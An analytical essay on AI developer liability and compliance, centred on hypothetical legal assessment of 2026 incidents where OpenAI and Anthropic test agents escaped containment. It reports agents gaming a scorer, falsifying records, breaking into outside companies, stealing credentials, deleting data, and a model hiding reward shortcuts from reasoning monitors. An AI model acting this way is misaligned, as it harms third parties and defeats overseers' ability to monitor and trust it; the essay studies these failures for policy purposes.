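American negligence law seldom compensates losses without physical injury or damage, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no claim against its careless developer. Ramakrishnan's first change would extend the developer's duty of care to economic or emotional harm when the model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Shops that lost three days' sales in the blackout but suffered no physical damage might then be able to recover those losses if the developer had been careless.

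The second change concerns the evidence of carelessness that a claimant normally has to produce before a judge will let a jury decide the case. Under Ramakrishnan's "malfunction doctrine", the model's behaviour would be enough evidence if it was clearly flawed, for instance because a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. Disabling a grid's safety system probably qualifies. This would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many outside specialists used to work for AI developers and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

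The jury could still find for the developer. In the blackout case it probably would if it believed the evidence about testing and staffing, and the victims would then bear the loss. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove after a malfunction that it had taken reasonable care. That would amount to a reasonable-steps defence in civil law, where a developer that failed to prove it would pay compensation rather than be convicted. He expects the milder version to solve most of the problem.

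The table shows who would probably bear the cost of the blackout if the developer was careful. The victims might also have a claim against the electricity company or the saboteur.

| Proposal | The agent acts by itself | A saboteur tricks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence | Victims; no conviction | Victims; no conviction |
| Weil's strict liability | Developer | Developer, if the misuse was foreseeable |
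| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Developer | Developer |
| Model bill on product liability | Developer, if the model was defective | Developer, if the model was defective |
| Ball's certification | Victims | Victims, possibly even if the developer was careless |
| Ramakrishnan's negligence | Probably victims | Probably victims |

Slabe's offence is about punishment, so a state could combine it with any of the other proposals. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability where compensation is the main aim.

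### Liability as a reason not to look

Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that liability for negligence would discourage companies from investigating their risks. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability to pay compensation could discourage companies from disclosing harm as well as looking for it. This is especially worrying in AI because developers have most of the expertise, and society depends on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands.

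Suppose the developer's engineers had proposed testing whether the agent would disable a safety system. A bad result would have forced the company to delay the launch or keep a document that a claimant could use in court, which gave it a reason not to run the test. Strict liability reduces this problem before release, because the developer pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so skipping the test doesn't protect it. But once the model is in use, the developer has a strong reason to avoid discovering that its model caused an unexplained accident.

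Large liabilities can also make a company more reckless. A developer that expects a court judgment large enough to bankrupt it might rush out another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. If that model caused a second disaster, the company would be no worse off than in the bankruptcy it already expected.

A reasonable-steps defence partly addresses the warning, because a developer that had avoided testing would have little evidence to show a court. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer's system caused the harm, so the developer could gain by documenting its precautions well while keeping poor records of what its models did.

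The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep both kinds of record for at least six years. If any were missing, a court could assume the worst about the developer's controls, testing or security. The assumption would not cover whether the model caused the harm, the question on which missing logs might help the developer most. A legislature could fix this by letting courts draw the same inference about causation.

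Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for harm, disclose it or employ competent independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe without employing such investigators. He also suggests penalties for a developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. These rules would make ignorance of harm more expensive, but they apply only after a successful lawsuit, which may never happen if nobody connects the harm to the model.

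Another possibility is to bar claimants from using investigators' findings in damages claims. Congress has done this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, so that investigators can concentrate on preventing the next accident. A similar rule for AI might make developers more candid, but if it covered their own tests, it would deprive victims of the best evidence.

Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can solve the problem. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks developers must have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work before any harm occurs.

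### The federal drafts of late 2026

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care under which companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

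A developer would therefore have to justify its precautions before anything went wrong, which would give it a reason to investigate. But the negotiators had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so nobody could tell who would bear the burden of proof if the secretary was not satisfied, or whether victims could sue. In a letter, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen others urged senators to let the government set binding safety standards itself.

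The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that the committee could not vote on a bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, relies on supervision instead of liability. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill as introduced would require large developers to follow a published safety framework and undergo yearly audits. The very largest would also need a government-licensed evaluator to assess whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois does not require its auditors to make that judgement.

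The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. After the blackout, the secretary might use this power to stop the agent, but the Act would not require a careful developer to compensate anyone. The Act would override new state rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reporting but preserve generally applicable laws, so a negligence claim would probably survive.

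Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. It would also require outside evaluators, but they would not need a licence. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet California's thresholds for death, injury or damage.

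The government would therefore have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas the Senate negotiators were considering making developers show that they had taken care. The two rules could lead to opposite results if nobody understood a model's risks.

Critics objected most to the weak evaluators and the obstacles to blocking a model. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might protect the public less than existing law does.

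Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, shares these criticisms but praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other objections.

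By 4 December, three other proposals had become the main ones in Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which did not have Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

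Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to specifying who pays for the blackout. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to cover an agent that disables a grid to finish an update. However, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

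## The 2026 security-test incidents judged by a reasonable-steps standard

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By September it had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both developers published detailed accounts, so we can consider whether each could prove that it had taken reasonable steps.

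No court has judged these facts. This hypothetical exercise assumes a law like Slabe's proposed offence, but with a harm threshold low enough to cover the break-ins. Gaps in the evidence would therefore count against the developer.

Most of the evidence comes from the potential defendants. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Anthropic published an assessment in September. The main outside source is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, which did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents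 did than of how careful OpenAI was. Anthropic has agreed to a broader METR investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### The break-ins

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone, with no internet access.

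According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for clues about how to fool the automatic scorer. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They took credentials, private data and source code. About 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released publicly that week.

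Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
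- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | One in January, the others from April |
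| Developer found out | 20 July | 24 July; August for the January incident |
| Developer began telling victims | 20 July | 27 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July; September for the January incident |

### Was the risk known beforehand?

OpenAI could argue that the attack was unprecedented. The company describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. A court following the Pottage decision would ask what was apparent at the time, rather than what was widely known by August.

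But a prosecutor would only need to show that OpenAI knew its agents were getting out of their test environments, not that it expected an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own timeline would help to show this. On 8 May an agent that lacked the files for its task tried to break through to the internet. By 26 May others had succeeded, and at about that time an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Also on 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create projects on its site, although OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. On 26 June agents took administrator control of a shared service that supplied them with software.

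There were public warnings too. METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, though some may have come to light too late to count as warnings.

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Such ignorance helped Pottage as an individual, but it helps a company less, because the court would also judge the company's procedures for passing warnings upwards. We do not know whom the internal team told in May. The outside investigators could not look into it because OpenAI had set 26 June as the start of the period they examined.

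Anthropic had less warning. It says its tests before release gave no sign of anything this severe, although it had already described milder forms of the two behaviours it now blames, dismissing inconvenient evidence and pursuing a task recklessly. One earlier model, for example, had used its computer access to search for users' credentials.

A prosecutor would probably concentrate on the open internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that switching off a model's safeguards for a hacking test is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic therefore knew that the test's safety depended on containment. It has not said whether anyone noticed signs of the January break-in at the time. If anyone did, the later incidents would be much harder to excuse.

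### Who checked that the test environment was closed?

In Anthropic's case, apparently nobody checked every route to the internet before the tests. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open without either realising. Anthropic accepts that such a check could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also concedes that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

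Anthropic's lawyers would point to Irregular's expertise and to the resources Anthropic was putting into security. In April it had begun a company-wide security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. But the prosecutor could quote Anthropic's own assessment: "What this work missed was evaluations". The drive shows that Anthropic took security seriously in general, but it doesn't show that Anthropic took care over these tests.

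Australian Clinical Labs and TSB's Abarca were both faulted for relying on contractors whose work they had reason to question. Anthropic may have had no such reason, but its check would have been far easier, because finding out whether a machine can reach the internet takes minutes, while judging whether a supplier is ready to run a bank's computers takes months. Anthropic's contract with Irregular is not public, so we do not know who had agreed to cut the test environment off from the internet or whether Irregular ever confirmed in writing that this had been done.

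OpenAI's environment had real barriers, and the agents got past them partly by finding previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which a check for known weaknesses would have missed. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over the shared service, it shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement with tighter restrictions, and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day.

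However, OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet within minutes of midnight that night. The prosecutor would ask why anyone expected the replacement to withstand agents that had just taken over the original. In its account of the repairs, OpenAI does not mention any attempt to break into the new service before the tests resumed, or say who approved the restart. The prosecutor might also ask whether the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July put pressure on that decision. Nothing public suggests that it did, but OpenAI would need documents to answer the question.

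### How long did detection take?

OpenAI's security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but not while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It realised that its agents were responsible on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the report's main findings.

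OpenAI now runs automatic monitors over its models' written reasoning during tests. It says these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors should help in future tests, but they could weaken a reasonable-steps defence, because OpenAI already used similar ones on its internal coding agents and had not extended them to most research work. A prosecutor could cite the new monitors as evidence that the precaution had been possible, as the ICO did with Capita's repairs.

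Detecting that an agent has reached the internet from a sealed test is much simpler than reconstructing a complicated attack, as Wijk and colleagues did. Their work is therefore weak support for an argument the defence could make, that monitoring on this scale is hard. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse some 1,300 agents' records, and still had to rely on AI assistants that made mistakes.

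Anthropic took about three months to discover the April break-ins and about seven months to discover the one in January. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The test runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to intervene. Anthropic had no alert to act on, unlike Capita, which had one but took 58 hours to respond.

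In its favour, Anthropic looked for incidents without a complaint from any victim, and the first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the January incident, so it later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it has not published the size of its earlier samples or whether they included any of these runs.

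Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. The defence could use this result to show that a reasonable developer might have had a monitor and still missed the worst case, but the result would not explain why most of the tests had no live monitor.

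### Could someone stop the tests, and did they?

The case against OpenAI would probably depend on the response to an alert on 27 June. The alert led on-call staff to the ExploitGym tests, where they found agents using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator control the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July, when the volume of their activity crashed the service.

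In its defence, OpenAI would argue that, as far as staff could tell, the trouble was confined to its own research network. A competent team might have decided to keep watching, and even the SFO tolerates isolated failures. But a pause would only have delayed OpenAI's research. Staff also learned about the message board more than a week before the tests resumed on 7 July, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it when they resumed.

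OpenAI has since introduced a rule for serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI could have written this rule in May with almost no effort. The company has not published the guidance that staff had on 27 June, their reasons for letting the test continue, or whether they had authority to stop it themselves. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if staff followed a sensible written procedure but made a poor judgement than if they had no procedure.

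On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents extended their control over OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt every test of a given kind at once, which suggests that it had no quick way to do so before.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. Before then, nobody could stop the runs because nobody knew what was happening. A prosecutor would point out that in January the model itself had been unable to abort the exercise. It is unclear why, because Anthropic hasn't yet investigated that incident in depth.

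If the defence cited the research model that stopped by itself, a court would be unlikely to count that as a precaution, because Anthropic concedes that the good outcome may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack.

### What changed afterwards, and who was told?

OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment, tightened network access and arranged for staff to receive serious alerts at any hour. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the test. Outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now:

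- confirm before every test that the environment is sealed;
- check that the task can be solved;
- state which systems are off limits;
- monitor the run as it happens.

Like Ultra's reforms, these changes came too late to establish a defence but could help either company to settle. Prosecutors could also use them as a list of steps that each developer thought practical within weeks. One such step is checking that tasks can be solved. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI has not said whether it knew before July that so many tasks might be impossible.

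Even so, researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. A developer could cite these results to argue that no reasonable precaution would have worked. The prosecutor would answer that a developer that cannot rely on its model's behaviour has more reason to check its security controls.

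Both developers told the victims fairly soon after finding out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and made the incident public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic waited from Friday 24 July to Monday 27 July to notify Irregular and the three organisations it then knew about, and initially could not reach one of them. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police before it learned who was behind it. Its chief executive said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The absence of malice would matter in a prosecution for hacking, but not under a reasonable-steps defence.

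Anthropic's quick disclosure led it to overstate what it knew. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A law meant to encourage early disclosure has to tolerate honest mistakes like this, as California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does.

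On the public evidence, both developers would probably lose. OpenAI had better containment but ignored more warnings, while Anthropic had fewer warnings but omitted a basic check. Moving the burden of proof to the prosecutor might help OpenAI, which could argue that competent teams would have disagreed about whether to stop the test on 27 June. It would help Anthropic less, because Anthropic has admitted most of what a prosecutor would need to prove.

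### Did the law require a report?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was "arguably" not a critical safety incident under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force in July. The attack caused no death, injury or enormous damage, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. That category has three elements:

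1. **The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** They think this is arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking ability and its designers did not plan for an attack on a real company.
3. **It demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and was a long way from a disaster on the scale the statute describes.

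The August reports strengthen the case on the first element but do not settle it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents in their data had falsified parts of their activity records. But those were small trials, and the falsified records were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A court would have to decide whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". On the third element, a prosecutor could quote OpenAI's statement that the agents' abilities "represent a critical shift in the security landscape".

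It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the research model, because public information does not confirm that the model's training passed the law's computing threshold. LawAI's SB 53 explainer for technical staff goes slightly further than Arnold and Llerena, saying the breach "likely did not qualify". The case for a compulsory report on Anthropic's incidents looks even weaker, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

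Even a compulsory report would have contained very little. California requires only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met these requirements without mentioning the events of May or 27 June.

OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why its duty to do so is uncertain too. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the research model was never on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement gives the duty a firmer basis. OpenAI did not report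 a separate incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover the Hugging Face attack. LawAI proposes requiring a report whenever a model bypasses its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. Under that rule and California's existing 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by about 10 June, a month before the attack, if the internal team's observations in late May counted as discovery.

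LawAI also wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that duty, a deadline that starts on discovery would have required nothing of Anthropic between January and July.

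## Why compliance becomes box-ticking, and what counters it

LawAI proposes that developers have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A court would then have to decide whether a developer's procedures were reasonable. The developer could easily produce a monitoring policy, a staff rota and a training record, but would find it much harder to prove that its monitors would catch an agent breaking into another company's systems. This difference encourages box-ticking, which means doing what the record requires without reducing the risk. A reasonable-steps defence could make this worse, because a defendant wins by producing evidence of its precautions.

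### Measures that are easy to prove

American companies have had a strong reason to collect such evidence since 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission began to offer much lower fines to companies with an "effective compliance program". In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that a programme's outward signs are easy to copy, while courts struggle to tell whether it works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can adopt a code of conduct and a training course to reduce its liability without reducing the misconduct. Honest companies then have to pay for the same measures, whether or not they help, because courts treat companies without them harshly.

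Krawiec also reviewed the research on codes of conduct, diversity training and the kind of programme the Sentencing Commission recommends. There were few studies, their results were mixed, and many of the most rigorous found no effect. This evidence was a reason to doubt the programmes, but it didn't prove that they never work. Krawiec accepted that most managers probably use them sincerely.

Hui Chen saw many such programmes as the US Justice Department's compliance consultant from 2015 to 2017. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) reports that companies under investigation routinely produced large binders of policies and counted their financial controls, but offered no evidence of having tested them. A company might describe its whistleblower hotline without knowing how many employees used it. Companies also reported how often they had trained the wrongdoers on the rules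 they broke.

One of those wrongdoers was Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee who had received seven training sessions and 35 reminders about bribery before he bribed a government official. The Justice Department charged Peterson in 2012 but not the bank, and many people took this as approval of the bank's programme. Peterson said that employees could dial into a training call, give their names and put the phone down. He had an interest in blaming the training, and no programme stops everyone, but the bank's attendance record would have looked the same whether or not he had listened.

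A survey by Deloitte and *Compliance Week*, cited by Chen and Soltes, found that companies most often judge their training by how many employees finish it. About 70 per cent of companies tried to measure whether their compliance programmes worked, but only a third of those, or fewer than a quarter of all the companies, were confident that they had the right measures.

Accurate figures can still mislead. Suppose two companies each report that they disciplined five employees for breaking the rules. In the first, only those five broke them. In the second, 50 did, and managers excused the other 45, including the best salespeople.

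More recently, Grant Ho and colleagues measured how much training changed what people did. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), they sent ten rounds of simulated fraudulent emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. They found no significant link between having recently completed the compulsory annual course and resisting the emails. They also randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training, shown when someone fell for an email. On average, trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The study covered one employer and one type of risk, but a court would have learned very little from a 95 per cent completion rate there about how well the staff could spot a fraudulent email.

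### When common practice becomes the legal standard

A judge can expose a hollow policy by asking how it works. American harassment law is a good test of whether judges do this, because it contains something close to a reasonable-steps defence. When a supervisor creates a hostile working environment without the employer's knowledge, the employer is liable unless it proves both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided.

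The Supreme Court adopted this defence in 1998 without making a written policy either compulsory or sufficient. Krawiec found that many lower courts treated a policy as both. In a 2002 case, an employer won with a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaints procedure that the employee had not used. In another case, an appeal court held that an employer with only a general anti-discrimination policy "could never show" reasonable care.

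The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this happens. When a law is vague, employers adopt policies and create offices to show that they take it seriously. Lawyers and consultants recommend the same measures to their other clients. Once most large employers have them, judges begin to see them as the mark of a fair employer, which gives the remaining employers a reason to adopt them too. The companies that the law is supposed to control therefore help decide what it requires. Edelman called the measures "symbolic" where they signalled compliance without necessarily achieving it. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that judges increasingly relied on these measures.

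*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined whether this reliance was linked to which side won. The sample was 1,024 discrimination rulings, roughly one in fifty of those made by the federal district and appeal courts between 1965 and 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had relied on any of 45 kinds of policy or procedure, and whether the judge had analysed its quality, even minimally.

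Each policy that a judge relied on without examining was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, compared with about 70 per cent for each policy that the judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate. Judges also relied on unexamined policies nearly twice as often as they examined policies and approved them. By 1999, more than 35 per cent of district court rulings relied on at least one unexamined policy.

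In one case that Krieger and colleagues describe, the employer's policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The policy also did not promise to protect people who complained. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

The study cannot show that unexamined policies caused employees to lose, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its policy to support the result. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The link also appeared in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. But the study did not measure whether the policies prevented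 discrimination, so some of these employers may have deserved to win.

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) examined the effects of these programs at 805 American companies over 32 years. It used the number of women in management as an indirect measure, because women often leave a job after being harassed, though that number can change for many other reasons. Companies that introduced formal complaints procedures, which courts had encouraged, went on to have fewer women managers, as did companies that trained all their employees in what was forbidden. Companies that trained managers to notice trouble and step in went on to have more. Two training courses that look much the same in a company's records may have opposite effects.

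Judges could make the same mistake with frontier developers, who are few and have similar safety frameworks. If a court accepted the usual contents of a framework as proof of reasonable care, the developers would in effect have set their own standard.

Courts do not always defer to a company's compliance programme, as the case of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, shows. In 2012 Airbus commissioned an outside review of its anti-bribery programme and won an award for its design. It also had written policies on agents and several committees to review payments to them. But the judge who approved its bribery settlement said these procedures were "easily bypassed or breached", and Airbus paid a €991 million fine in the UK.

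Tom McNeill, in *Corporate culture and how to prevent bribery, fraud and other economic crimes*, thinks the judge reasoned from the outcome. In his view, dishonest people at Airbus deceived the committees with false invoices and misleading information, and any programme looks poor once someone has evaded it. This is the opposite of the problem in the discrimination cases. The difference may be partly one of timing, because a company in a bribery settlement has already accepted that something serious went wrong, while the American judges were often still deciding whether any discrimination had occurred.

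McNeill's objection is weaker when applied to the independence of the Airbus committees, some of whose members knew about the wrongdoing or took part in it. A company can check in advance whether the people who approve payments are independent of those who benefit from them, so criticising it for not checking does not depend on hindsight.

### Records written for a later defence

People who expect to defend a decision later may write the record to support their defence. A file marked "reviewed and approved" is safer for a company in court than a memo in which an engineer describes how the system might fail. Eventually, producing the file can become the main purpose of the work.

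The Nimrod Review of 2009 found that this had happened with a military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a hot-air duct, a danger created by design decisions decades earlier. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find such dangers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

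Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented its work in 2004, it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's team failed to notice. QinetiQ, the company hired to give independent advice, supported the safety case without checking it properly.

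Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash. He had the benefit of hindsight, but anyone could have seen at the time that most of the entries were unfinished. He recommended calling these documents "risk cases" and keeping them short. People who set out to prove that an aircraft is safe tend to look for reassurance, and having to list its risks gives them a reason to look for faults.

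Google has described an AI training run with a similar result. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training they sometimes find shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, and developers often discover these by reading the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explained that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

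Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

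If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 the model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, including 46 it didn't mention. A reviewer who counted only suspicious words would have reported a great improvement. The run was small, and Google did not release the resulting model. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably responsible. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

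The experiment is evidence about AI training, not employees, but a law could give employees a similar incentive if frank internal documents were usually the most damaging evidence against their company. Capita's own records were damaging evidence against it. Courts could weaken this incentive by counting a frank warning in the company's favour when managers acted on it.

### How specific should the standard be?

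A legislature could try to avoid these problems by listing exactly what companies must do. An American appeal court showed in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) why some precision is necessary. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of personal information about 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

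The court refused to enforce the order. It assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair business practice, but objected that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any specific practice. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had omitted some precaution. An expert for the FTC would say that a reasonable programme included it, and an expert for LabMD would say the opposite. The court could not use the order to decide which expert was right, so it would be punishing LabMD for breaking a rule LabMD could not have known.

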